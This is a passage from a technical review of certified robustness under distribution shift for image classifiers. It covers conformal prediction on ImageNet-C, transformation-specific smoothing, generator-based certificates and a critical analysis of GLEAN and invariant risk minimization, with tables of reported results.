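Comparisons between methods need more caution, because part of a gap in worst-case loss can come from confidence alone. Another method, G2DM, had a slightly higher accuracy on art (75.7%) but a worst-case loss of 11.57. Multiplying all the final class scores by ten does not change any prediction or any distance between features, but it makes the cross-entropy loss on confident mistakes much larger. The framework also allows classification error as the loss, which this scaling does not affect.

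Mehra and colleagues present their curves of worst-case loss, which show how quickly a guarantee weakens with distance, as a test that needs no target data. But to use the curves, a developer must also know how far away the target is. The distance in the table is calculated from labeled target images, and anyone who has those can measure the loss directly.

### Prediction sets on corrupted images

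Instead of guaranteeing the accuracy of a single label, conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the correct one at a stated rate. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tested how well such sets can cope with a Wasserstein radius on ImageNet-C, the ImageNet version of the corruption benchmark. The basic method has three steps:

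1. For each of 1,000 labelled clean images, compute a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the correct class.
2. Find the threshold that about 90% of these scores do not exceed.
3. For a new image, return every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

If shift raises the scores by at most η, adding η to the threshold restores the guarantee. Here η limits the largest change in any score, rather than the average distance that images move. A second model of shift also allows a share s of the scores to change arbitrarily. In that case, the developer chooses a threshold that covers 90% plus s of the clean scores and then adds η to it.

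Long and colleagues tested Gaussian noise, motion blur and fog at five severities, with 49,000 corrupted images in each of 200 trials. With no allowance for shift, coverage under Gaussian noise fell from 87% at the lowest severity to 50% at the highest. The next table shows the results for the mildest motion blur. "Sampling margin" is the extra allowance for having only 1,000 calibration images.

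| Allowance for shift | Sampling margin | Average coverage (%) | Trials with at least 90% coverage (%) | Median set size | Trials in which sets contain all 1,000 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 87.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0 |
| η = 0.008 | Higher share of scores | 94.8 | 100 | 4.4 | 3 |
| η = 0.002, s = 0.02 | Higher share of scores | 96.0 | 100 | 6.8 | 0 |
| η = 0.002, s = 0.02 | 0.02 added to threshold | 96.7 | 98 | 10.7 | 34 |

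At the next severity, the sets grow steeply with η but more slowly with s, provided that η is small. The growth can be steep because a small increase in the threshold can admit many more classes. A threshold of 0.97 admits every class with a probability of at least 0.03, so a set can contain at most 33 classes. Adding 0.02 lowers the cutoff to 0.01 and allows up to 100 classes. Adding 0.03 admits all 1,000, which keeps the guarantee true but makes the set useless.

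An η as small as 0.008 would also be hard to justify from a distance between images. If the score were an average over Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, it could change by up to 0.8 per unit of distance, so the guarantee would hold only if no image moved by more than 0.01.

Scores without an upper limit give better results. In another experiment, Long and colleagues predicted where vehicles would be six seconds later and calibrated the error on vehicles driving straight ahead. The resulting circle had a radius of 20.3 metres and contained only 66.9% of turning vehicles. An allowance of 8 metres increased the radius to 31.1 metres and coverage to 91.8%.

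Long and colleagues treat the allowance as an input to all these methods. On ImageNet-C, they chose η = 0.002 and s = 0.02 so that one of the methods would reach 90% coverage at the lowest severity, which requires labelled corrupted images. They describe it as an open problem to estimate the allowance from data and include the estimation error in the guarantee.

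## Certificates for a shift that can be described or learned

Kumar and colleagues used the parameters of a colour change to bound a classifier's average accuracy over a whole domain. A certificate for a single image can also use parameters instead of pixel distance, as DeformRS does for rotation. A similar certificate for brightness might prove that the label stays the same for every shift of up to 40%.

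*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) certified classifiers against more than ten changes of this kind and obtained the first non-trivial results on full-size ImageNet photographs. Its certificates also give a guarantee for some new domains. If every target image is a source image with the same label and its brightness shifted within the certified range, accuracy on the target is at least the certified accuracy on the source. This guarantee requires a limit on every image's change, not only on the average change as in the bound of Kumar and colleagues.

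### Why brightness is easy

A brightness shift adds the same number b to every pixel value. Because the shift is additive, like the colour changes that Kumar and colleagues studied, the usual radius formula applies, with the size of b in place of pixel distance. At a noise level of σ = 0.4, certifying shifts of up to 0.4 requires only about 84% of the vote. A shift of 0.4 moves a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photograph by about 155 in pixel distance.

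Contrast is harder to certify because it multiplies the pixel values and so changes the effect of any later brightness noise. Li and colleagues first bound how many votes can be lost this way and then apply the shift. With σ = 0.4 for both parameters, certifying a 40% cut in contrast together with a brightness shift of 0.4 requires more than 99% of the vote. The proof also does not account for pixel values being clipped to white.

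Gaussian blurs add up as brightness changes do when measured by the square of their width, and so do translations if the image is reflected at its borders. The ceiling of 3.8σ for 100,000 noise samples still applies. For translation noise of σ = 20, this ceiling is 76 pixels, so Li and colleagues certified no images against 100-pixel shifts at that noise level. They certified 50.0% at σ = 30.

### Why rotation needs an extra bound

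Rotation is not exactly additive, because each rotation blends neighbouring pixels. Li and colleagues allow for this interpolation error, which the DeformRS certificates leave out, by returning to pixel noise:

1. Choose N evenly spaced angles from −30° to 30° and rotate the image by each.
2. Compute an ordinary pixel certificate for each rotated copy. Let R be the smallest radius.
3. Compute an upper limit M on the pixel distance between the image at any angle in the range and the nearest of the N copies.
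4. If all the copies get the same label and M is less than R, that label holds at every angle.

To find M, Li and colleagues measure the distance at many intermediate angles, then use a Lipschitz constant to bound how much it can grow between them. On CIFAR-10 they used 556 rotated copies and 200 angles in each gap, which took less than two seconds per image. M does not depend on the classifier, so they can reuse it for other networks. The votes take far more computation. At 10,000 noise samples per copy, one image could need over five million classifications, although the procedure stops early when a copy fails or clearly passes.

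The table gives accuracies on 500 ImageNet photographs, in per cent. The attacks search for the most harmful change within the range.

| Change | Range | Certified accuracy | Smoothed classifier, unchanged images | Smoothed classifier, under attack | Ordinary network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0 | 72.2 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| Contrast and brightness | ±40% each | 61.4 | – | 68.4 | 0.0 |
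| Gaussian blur | squared width up to 36 | 51.6 | 59.2 | 52.6 | 8.2 |
| Translation | up to 100 pixels | 50.0 | 72.6 | 69.2 | 46.2 |
| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4 | 46.2 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Scaling | ±30% | 26.4 | 50.8 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

With the Hoeffding margin for 500 images subtracted, the brightness result guarantees about 64.5% accuracy on any version of this domain with brightness shifts of up to 40%.

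The ordinary network classified 74.4% of unchanged images correctly. Smoothing over brightness lowered this by about two percentage points, while the pixel noise used for rotation lowered it by 28. Under attack, the smoothed classifier was hardly more accurate than the ordinary network for rotation, and much less accurate for scaling. A developer who expects only changes of scale would get a proof, but also a less accurate classifier.

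Li and colleagues also tested a classifier trained for blur, brightness, contrast and translation on the most severe images in CIFAR-10-C. It was right on 67.4% of them, compared with 53.9% for an ordinary network. On ImageNet-C the figures were 21.9% and 18.3%. These accuracies are measured rather than certified, since no certificate in *TSS* covers fog or frost.

### Learning a shift from examples

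The effect of fog on a photograph has no known short formula. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter proposed learning such a change from pairs of images, one clean and one altered. They train a conditional variational autoencoder, whose generator G(x, z) takes a clean image x and a short list of hidden variables z and returns an altered version of x. The learned perturbation set consists of all the images G can make from x with z within a chosen radius.

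Wong and Kolter certified classifiers over such sets by adding random noise to z, which leaves a small chance of error. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, replaced the sampling with exact reasoning:

1. Make altered copies of the training images, with the strength of the change chosen at random.
2. Train a generator with eight hidden variables on the pairs. The training scales the variables so that each roughly follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
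3. Feed the generator's output into the classifier. For a fixed test image, the two now form a single network that takes z and returns class scores.
4. Use a verifier to prove that this network gives the correct label for every z of size at most δ.

The generator's last layer is the hard part to verify. It uses the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve, to turn each number into a pixel value between 0 and 1. A 28 by 28 MNIST image needs 784 sigmoids and a CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072. Many verifiers work with functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, which they can check piece by piece. A sigmoid has no straight pieces, so a verifier encloses it between straight lines. The enclosed region also contains points that are not on the curve, and the verifier may find a counterexample there that no real input produces.

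Earlier methods drew the lines once and got stuck at this point. Wu and colleagues redraw them where necessary:

1. Enclose every sigmoid between two lines and search for a counterexample. If there is none, the proof is complete.
2. If there is one, compare its sigmoid values with the true curve. If they all match, the classifier really does fail on a generated image.
3. Otherwise, add tighter bounds at sigmoids that do not match, and search again.

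Suppose a false counterexample has a sigmoid output of 0.6 at input 0, where the true value is 0.5. The new bound is two straight segments that meet at 0.5, so it rules this point out. Adding thousands of bounds at once would slow the verifier down, so the procedure adds at most 30 in the first round and doubles the limit each round after that.

Refinement gave a modest gain. For one pair of networks on each data set, the average δ proved with straight-line bounds alone was 0.104 for sheared MNIST digits and 0.219 for CIFAR-10 images in fog. Splitting the ReLU units into cases raised these to 0.139 and 0.273, and refinement raised them further to 0.157 and 0.287. Over all ten pairs, refinement improved on the case-splitting results by between about 5% and 13%.

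The next table shows how many of 100 test images Wu and colleagues certified within 20 minutes each, for ordinarily trained classifiers.

| Data set | Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST | Contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST | Gaussian blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST | Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
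| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Wu and colleagues chose only images that the classifier labelled correctly, so these counts are not certified accuracies. The gap between the two may be large on CIFAR-10, where the classifier has just two convolutional layers of three filters each and probably makes many mistakes. The rows are also hard to compare because each generator has its own scale for z.

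Training on generated images raised the certified share of correctly classified images, from 62.4% to 86.6% for sheared digits at δ = 0.1. Accuracy was a poor predictor of the certified share. Two other training methods had similar accuracies on generated images, 78.7% and 79.5%, but certified shares of 37.0% and 73.8%.

### Which real images the proof covers

The proof holds for every image that the generator makes from x with z in the certified region, but not for a real foggy photograph that the generator cannot reproduce exactly, even if it looks like one of those images.

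The certified region may also be a small part of what the generator can produce. If the eight hidden variables are independent standard normal variables, all eight lie within 0.5 of zero in only about 0.05% of random draws. But the output of a generator for a simple change such as brightness may depend on only one variable, in which case the region would contain about 38% of that output.

A developer could measure coverage with new pairs of real images that played no part in training. For each pair of a clean image x and its altered version x′, one searches for

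min over ‖z‖ ≤ δ of d(G(x, z), x′),

the distance from the real altered image to the closest one in the certified set. The developer then reports how many pairs have a distance below a stated limit. Wong and Kolter defined this measure and reported an average error of 0.005 for 12 severe corruptions of CIFAR-10. They also reported how large the sets must be. Half of the corrupted images had hidden variables within a radius of 3.9, and three quarters within 10.2. Their generator differs from those of Wu and colleagues, so the scales are not directly comparable, but both radii are far above 0.5.

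A small error still leaves a gap in the proof. Closing it would require an ordinary pixel certificate around every generated image, with a radius larger than the error. If 0.005 is the mean squared difference per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical Euclidean distance is about 4, which is about four times the largest radius that smoothing can certify at σ = 0.25.

Wu and colleagues show sample images from their generators but give no coverage figure. They cite a theorem of Wong and Kolter that a well-trained generator comes close to real altered images. They acknowledge that the theorem's conditions may fail in practice and recommend that people inspect the generated images. All the shifts in Wu and colleagues' experiments are computer-made corruptions, despite their paper's title. Wong and Kolter used real changes in one experiment, with about a thousand scenes photographed under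 25 lighting conditions. The average error on test scenes was 0.006.

If a developer already has labelled pairs from the target domain, the proof adds protection against variations of each image that the developer did not photograph, such as slightly thicker fog, as long as the generator can produce them.

### Voting over styles without a certificate

*On the Fly Neural Style Smoothing for Risk-Averse Domain Generalization* (Mehra, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for classifying images in unfamiliar styles. The method redraws a test image in the styles of 10 or 15 randomly chosen training images and classifies each version. The classifier returns the most frequent label unless that label's share of the vote is below a threshold, in which case it abstains and refers the image to an expert.

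The procedure resembles randomized smoothing, but Mehra and colleagues say they do not aim to certify robustness to style changes. A certificate would need a limit on how much the redrawn versions can differ when the test image changes style, and they have none. The style-transfer network standardizes the mean and variance of each feature channel, so a new style that altered only these would not change the vote, but real styles alter more. The vote is also too small for strong statistical claims, since ten identical answers out of ten show only that that answer's true share is above 50.1% at 99.9% confidence.

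Mehra and colleagues therefore judge the method by the classifier's accuracy on the inputs it answers, averaged over all abstention rates. Voting usually gave better results than using the network's own confidence to decide when to abstain, because networks are often confidently wrong on new styles. Extra training on redrawn images raised the score in 46 of 48 comparisons. For networks trained only on the photographs in PACS, the score rose from 0.66 to 0.69 on the other three styles, and from 0.52 to 0.68 when those images were also severely corrupted.

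### Work from 2025 and 2026

Certificates based on generators need plenty of examples of each change. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, avoid this by describing the change in words. CLIP and similar models compare images with written class descriptions by turning both into vectors. Two descriptions, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", define a plane in the space of vectors. Yang and colleagues rotate the part of the image vector that lies in this plane and keep the rest fixed. Each class score is then a simple function of the angle φ,

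a·cos φ + b·sin φ + c,

so they can calculate exactly where the label changes. In one example, the label stays "gyoza" until the change is 77% complete and then becomes "samosa".

This certificate also has a coverage problem, because it assumes that similarity to a text vector measures how triangular the dumpling is and that nothing else in the image vector changes. The vector of a real photograph of a triangular gyoza may lie outside the set of vectors the certificate covers.

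Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, learn the likely directions of change without a generator. They find the 500 images most similar to a test image and add noise mainly in the directions in which those images differ. On 100 photographs of faces, a smile classifier had a certified accuracy of 92% at σ = 0.5, compared with 45% for ordinary noise. But σ means different things in the two methods. Ordinary noise changes every pixel value by about 0.5, while the new noise is half as large as the variation among the similar images.

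The certificate from Niazi and colleagues also assumes that the noise stays fixed while the image changes. On a new domain, an operator who received the changed image would find different neighbours and use different noise, and the proof does not cover the resulting vote.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) provides certificates against noise in a generator's hidden variables and, separately, against random errors in the human-readable concepts that some classifiers use as an intermediate step.

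Other researchers use learned image models to verify whole control systems, such as a vehicle that steers by camera. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) built an image model entirely from operations that standard verifiers can bound. It reproduced unseen camera frames more faithfully than older generators with up to 130 times as many parameters. On the colour version of their benchmark, they determined whether the system was safe for over 80% of its possible states. Realistic sensors are hard to model, especially when environmental conditions disturb them, according to *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025).

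Safety proofs for vision-based autonomous systems often assume a known distribution of perception errors, but that distribution may be wrong in a new environment. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) combine the proof with a separate check of the perception model against data. They tested the method on a synthetic example and a simulated car that has to climb a hill.

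## Training on features that stay predictive across domains

The certificates in the previous section require a formula, a learned generator or a description for every change the developer expects. Qiao and colleagues designed GLEAN (AAAI 2025) to avoid this requirement. GLEAN trains a classifier on several source domains to rely on features that predict the label equally well in all of them, then computes a pointwise certificate for each test image.

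GLEAN was far more accurate than earlier smoothing methods on three data sets in which a misleading cue reverses. Most of this improvement probably comes from a training penalty with known weaknesses. GLEAN's certified radii are valid in any domain, like those of any correctly certified classifier, but its theorems do not guarantee correct labels on a new domain.

### From the causal graph to a radius

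In the causal graph of Qiao and colleagues, an image depends on causal factors C, such as the shape of a digit, and on non-causal factors, such as its colour, but only C determines the label Y. They assume that

P(Y | C) is the same in every domain.

For the coloured digits, this means a given shape has the same chance of being labelled "high" in every domain. Nobody observes C directly, so the network has to learn features that stand in for it.

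GLEAN learns them with invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method for which Arjovsky and colleagues created Coloured MNIST. IRM looks for features on which one and the same final classifier is the best possible in every training domain. That condition is hard to enforce exactly, so developers usually add a penalty to the training loss instead. They multiply all the class scores by a number w and measure how steeply the loss in each domain changes at w = 1. If the scores already have the best scale for that domain, the slope is zero. With R_d as the prediction loss in domain d, training minimizes

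Σ [R_d + λ·(slope of R_d at w = 1)²],

where the sum runs over the training domains and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

On the coloured digits, colour is more reliable in one training domain (90%) than in the other (80%), so no single scale is best for a colour rule in both. If the rule always gives its chosen class a probability of 85%, the slopes are about 0.087 and −0.087, and their squares add up to 0.015. A shape rule with 75% confidence has no penalty, because shape matches the label equally often in both domains. But its prediction loss, summed over the two domains, is about 1.12, compared with 0.85 for the colour rule. The shape rule has the lower total loss only if λ is above about 19. Qiao and colleagues use λ = 10,000, after an initial period at λ = 1.

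The certificate comes from the design of the network:

1. An encoder Ψ turns the image x into a list of features, z = Ψ(x). Its layers are orthogonal, so they cannot increase the distance between two inputs. Between layers, the network sorts small groups of values, which cannot increase distances either. The encoder's Lipschitz constant L is therefore 1.
2. A final linear layer β assigns a label to z.
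3. To certify an image, add Gaussian noise to z 100,000 times, let β classify the results and compute a radius R_z from the votes in the usual way.
4. Divide by L. The certified radius for the image is R_z/L.

Dividing R_z by L is valid because changing the image by less than R_z/L changes the features by less than R_z, which is too little to change the result of the vote.

### Results on three reversed correlations

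Qiao and colleagues tested GLEAN on Coloured MNIST and on two collections of real images. They built a smile recognition task from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with blond hair as the misleading cue. They also used clip art and sketches of animals and vehicles from DomainNet, with drawing style as the cue. In both tasks, the cue matches the label in 90% of one training domain and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test images. The networks were small, with three layers for the digits and four for the other images, which were reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

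The table compares GLEAN with whichever of the four smoothing methods from the coloured-digit experiments had the highest average certified radius (ACR).

| Data set | σ | GLEAN: accuracy (%) | GLEAN: ACR | GLEAN: mean radius when correct | Best baseline | Baseline: accuracy (%) | Baseline: ACR | Baseline: mean radius when correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 0.12 | 64.3 | 0.2466 | 0.38 | SmoothAdv | 27.2 | 0.0518 | 0.19 |
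| CelebA | 0.12 | 62 | 0.2326 | 0.38 | Gaussian | 31 | 0.1218 | 0.39 |
| DomainNet | 0.12 | 63 | 0.2088 | 0.33 | MACER | 28 | 0.1272 | 0.45 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.25 | 66.1 | 0.4100 | 0.62 | Consistency | 10.7 | 0.0997 | 0.93 |
| CelebA | 0.25 | 56 | 0.3772 | 0.67 | Gaussian | 32 | 0.1999 | 0.62 |
| DomainNet | 0.25 | 53 | 0.2749 | 0.52 | MACER | 27 | 0.2440 | 0.90 |

GLEAN has the higher ACR in every row, mainly because it gets more labels right. Its correct predictions have a smaller mean radius than the baseline's in four of the six rows.

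GLEAN's advantage is smallest on DomainNet. At σ = 0.25, its certified accuracy is 31% at radius 0.4, compared with 26% for MACER, but at radius 0.5 it has 22% and MACER has 26%. At radius 0.9, GLEAN has 13%, while MACER and Consistency both have 24%. Even at σ = 0.12, MACER and Consistency are ahead at the largest radius reported. Qiao and colleagues respond that the baselines achieve these large radii by giving up accuracy at small ones, which makes their robustness "somewhat meaningless". This objection is fair for a classifier with 27% accuracy on a two-class task.

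The DomainNet test set has only 200 images. All accuracies for DomainNet and CelebA are whole percentages, which suggests that the team certified just 100 images from each. On DomainNet at σ = 0.25, the lead of 0.03 in ACR is within the sampling error for either number. The difference between GLEAN's 53% accuracy there and the 50% expected from guessing is also within sampling error.

A classifier that always returns the same label is hard to beat on ACR. All three test sets have two equally common classes, so such a classifier would have an accuracy of 50% and an ACR of about 0.23 at σ = 0.12 and 0.48 at σ = 0.25. GLEAN's ACR is lower than that in four of the six rows. This is the defect of ACR that Sun and colleagues proved, and it does not mean that GLEAN is worse than a constant classifier. On the digits, GLEAN labels about 65% correctly, not far below the 75% limit for a classifier that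 ignores colour.

All three experiments test on data in which one correlation from the training data is reversed. The DomainNet test set contains clip art and sketches, but the training set also included both styles, so the results do not show how well GLEAN would perform on an unfamiliar style, in fog or at a new hospital.

### What the two theorems prove

The radius R_z/L is correct and needs no causal assumption. It holds for any encoder with Lipschitz constant L, including one that has learned only colour, and for any image in any domain. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (Zeng, Su and Huang, 2021) had already proved the same result to make certification faster. Only the last part of the network has to process the noisy copies, so certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes about 8 seconds instead of 12. Qiao and colleagues do not cite this work.

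In their first theorem, they also claim that images from any two domains get the same label under every feature perturbation shorter than R_z. Their explanation limits this to images whose learned features are identical. Under that condition, the claim is true of every classifier, since β must give identical features the same output. But the condition will rarely hold. For a green digit and its red copy, for example, the encoder would have to remove the colour difference completely.

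The proof is meant to show, more generally, that two images with the same predicted label also have equal vote shares under noise. It derives the equality of their predictions from the invariance assumption, but that assumption cannot support this step because it is about true labels and true causal factors, whereas the predictions come from a trained network. Equal labels also don't imply equal vote shares. Two images may get the same label even if the features of one lie 0.5 from the decision boundary and those of the other lie 0.05 from it, but a perturbation of length 0.1 can change only the second image's label.

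The second theorem, which converts the radius in feature space to a radius on the image, defines the wrong classifier. Its classifier adds noise to the image and takes a vote on β(Ψ(x + η)), but the certification procedure adds noise to the features and takes a vote on β(Ψ(x) + η). The two can disagree. Suppose the input is a single number, the encoder returns its absolute value, and β answers A if the result is below 0.5 and B otherwise. For an input of 0 and σ = 1, noise on the feature gives A 69% of the votes and a radius of 0.5. Noise on the input gives A only 38%, so the classifier in the theorem returns B. The theorem is false as written, but the published radii are unaffected because the procedure and the proof both use noise on the features. Zeng and colleagues define the classifier correctly.

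GLEAN's certificate is the ordinary margin certificate of a Lipschitz network, and computing it does not require noise. The final layer is linear and every task has two classes, so the decision boundary in feature space is flat. If z lies 0.3 from the boundary and σ is 0.12, the top class gets 99.4% of the noisy votes, and the smoothing formula converts this share back into a radius of 0.3. A developer could calculate that distance directly from the class scores and the last layer's weights. This would take one pass through the network instead of 100,000 noisy votes, eliminate sampling error, and remove the ceiling of about 0.46 on the radius at σ = 0.12.

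Neither theorem bounds the error on a new domain. A theorem that did would have to show that the learned features capture C and limit how much the distribution of C can change. Even if P(Y | C) stays the same, a new group of writers may raise the error by producing more digits that are hard to tell apart.

### How much the penalty contributes

The four baselines train without the invariance penalty, so comparing GLEAN with them does not separate the penalty's effect from that of the rest of the method. Qiao and colleagues also trained GLEAN without the penalty and found clearly worse results on all three data sets, which they show only as plots. Removing the Lipschitz constraint instead made the results slightly worse on the digits, worse on CelebA and better on DomainNet. This result is hard to interpret because, without the constraint, a radius in feature space does not correspond to any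 definite size of change to the image.

Results for IRM without a certificate suggest that its penalty produces most of GLEAN's gain. *Certifiable Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 training methods on seven data sets. On Coloured MNIST, IRM was 60.2% accurate, compared with 29.9% for ordinary training. GLEAN's 64.3% and 66.1% are only a little higher than IRM's result. On the other six data sets, which include PACS and the Camelyon17 hospital images, IRM was between 1.8 points worse and 1.2 points better than ordinary training. A developer therefore has little reason to expect GLEAN's improvement on coloured digits to carry over to a new hospital.

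Qiao and colleagues' comparison lacks results for the four baselines trained with the same penalty, and no paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to have retested or extended GLEAN.

### When invariant risk minimization fails

The IRM penalty can detect a misleading cue only if the cue's correlation with the label differs between the training domains. Even then, IRM can fail in several ways.

IRM can need many training domains. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model in which some features always have the same relationship to the label and others shift from domain to domain. When the image is a linear function of the features, IRM finds the best invariant classifier only if there are more training domains than shifting features, even with unlimited data from each domain. With fewer domains, the solution with the lowest loss uses shifting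 features and does better on the training domains than the invariant classifier.

GLEAN's experiments are close to the most favourable case, because they use two training domains and change a single correlation. Real hospitals may differ in scanners, stains, patients and record-keeping at once, and each of these can affect many image features.

For non-linear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a classifier that passes the test without being invariant. It uses only the stable features near the training data, and uses the shifting ones as well everywhere else. With 1,000 shifting features, it can differ from the invariant classifier on fewer than one training image in a trillion, and its penalty is close to zero. Yet its error is around 97.5% or higher on a distant domain where the correlations are strongly reversed. The construction proves that such a classifier exists, but doesn't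 show that training would find it. GLEAN's encoder might make it harder to learn, since a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 cannot switch abruptly from one set of features to another, but Qiao and colleagues do not examine this.

A different weakness comes from replacing the exact condition with the slope penalty. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced Coloured MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Shape is wrong in 10% of cases in every domain, while colour is wrong in 20% of cases in one training domain and 25% in the other. Shape is the better cue in both training domains, so ordinary training relies mostly on it, but the penalty increases the reliance on colour. The table shows the score each method gives to the class that shape suggests, and the squared-error loss in a test domain where colour is wrong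 90% of the time.

| Method | Score when colour agrees with shape | Score when colour disagrees | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Slope penalty with very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The slope penalty sets only one condition per domain, and some mixtures of shape and colour satisfy it no matter how often colour predicts the wrong label. Adding training domains does not help if colour is wrong in less than 28% of cases in each domain. With neural networks trained on real digit images, the penalty did about as well as ordinary training in this example, rather than worse.

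All three methods in the table assign the same label as one another to each input, so their accuracies are equal. But a certified radius depends on the margin between the classes, and the slope penalty leaves a small margin when shape and colour disagree, as they do in 82% of the test cases. In a certified classifier, the penalty could therefore make the radii smaller without changing any predictions.

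The slope penalty does lead to the shape rule in this model when the error rates are those of the standard coloured digits, which GLEAN used. Kamath and colleagues confirmed in experiments that training with the penalty gave a much lower test loss at these error rates than ordinary training. However, if a developer had chosen among the trained networks using the training domains, the chosen network would have had a higher test loss than a classifier that always gives a neutral score.

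Choosing λ is a related difficulty. Kamath and colleagues write that no principled way to choose it was known, and that Arjovsky and colleagues had used the test domain to select their settings. Qiao and colleagues do not explain how they chose 10,000, but they report that certified accuracy on the digits rose with λ up to that value, then levelled off between 10,000 and 1,000,000.

A very large λ can also prevent the network from learning anything. In a finite sample, the correlation between shape and label is never exactly equal in two domains, so even the shape rule has a small penalty. Kamath and colleagues showed that if the rates differ by half a percentage point, the strict version of the slope condition permits only the neutral score. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, predict that the IRM penalty gradually weakens a misleading feature, but that the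 penalty's effect may stop growing steadily with λ and drop sharply at large values. IRM's results varied in this irregular way in their experiments with small networks.

Other tests on coloured digits have been less favourable than GLEAN's. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) divided a different set of coloured digits into training domains in two ways, and IRM did no better than ordinary training with either division. A classifier given only greyscale images worked perfectly.

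### Replies and alternatives

Some of these failures depend on conditions that a developer can try to avoid. The non-linear construction of Rosenfeld and colleagues requires a target far from all the training data. Kamath and colleagues cite an argument by Ahuja, Wang and others that IRM can outperform ordinary training only if the domains overlap substantially. GLEAN's data sets have this overlap, since red low digits and green high digits also occur in training, though less often than in the test domain.

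Kamath and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, almost any two training domains are enough for the exact form of IRM to identify every feature that is invariant across a whole family of domains. A few numerical settings, such as how often colour is wrong, must determine the domain, and every probability must be an analytic function of these settings, which means a function so smooth that its values on any small interval determine it everywhere. There must also be finitely many possible inputs and labels. Continuity alone is not enough, because the relationship could change outside the range covered in training. The result for the slope penalty requires infinitely many training domains. In either case, the developer has to assume that the target domain belongs to the family.

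*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) compares the slope penalty with a proposed replacement, MRI, on noisy coloured digits. The test loss was 1.44 with ordinary training, 0.69 with the slope penalty and 0.64 with MRI, compared with 0.58 for an ideal classifier. Giving each class a probability of one half also produces a loss of 0.69. On an easier version of the task, the test loss was 0.47 at best with the slope penalty and 0.29 with MRI, compared with 0.24 for the ideal classifier.

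*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2025) describes an alternative that treats the source and target domains as random draws from one population of domains. Training then minimizes a high quantile of the loss across domains, such as the level that 90% of them stay below. Under certain conditions, this leads to the causal classifier as the quantile approaches 100%. This method would need many more than GLEAN's two training domains, because two are far too few to estimate a 90% quantile.

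David Lopez-Paz, who helped develop IRM, writes in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that the evidence of its superiority to ordinary training "was limited". One reason he gives is that each label contains only a few bits of information, so many different rules fit the training data. Another is that the exact optimization problem is too hard to solve, so developers use approximations such as the slope penalty.

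Some recent causal methods do give a guarantee for new domains, but it depends on how far the target is from the training domains. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) bounds the target loss by the highest loss in any training domain plus a term proportional to this distance. In an example from *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026), certified intervals designed for shifts of up to 0.2 contained only 30% of the correct values after a shift of 0.5. As with the Wasserstein certificates, the developer has to know the distance in advance.

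### Random disturbances of the features

Two years before GLEAN, Ye and colleagues proposed stochastic disturbance learning, which also adds noise to a network's internal features. It uses no causal graph or invariance penalty. For most of training, the network learns only from the highest-loss images in each batch, which is meant to keep examples away from the decision boundary. Towards the end, it learns from all the images again.

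For a two-class problem, let p be the average score of the predicted class under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on the features. The certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same if the features move by less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the single-share formula from randomized smoothing. A version with dropout, which sets randomly chosen features to zero, instead guarantees the prediction against changes to a limited number of features.

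This guarantee covers only disturbances of the features of a given image, although Ye and colleagues describe it as a guarantee of performance on new domains. The network has no Lipschitz constraint, so the radius cannot be converted into a change in the image's pixels as it can in GLEAN. The radius is also hard to interpret because it depends on the scale of the features. On PACS with σ = 3, certified accuracy began to fall substantially only at a radius of 8, but multiplying all the features by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten would put the decision boundary ten times as far away without changing any prediction.

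The certificate covers a new art style only if changing the style moves an image's features by less than the radius. Ye and colleagues do not measure how far the features move. They compute a new certificate for each image in the target style and check the prediction against the image's label, as Alhamoud and colleagues did for pixel noise.

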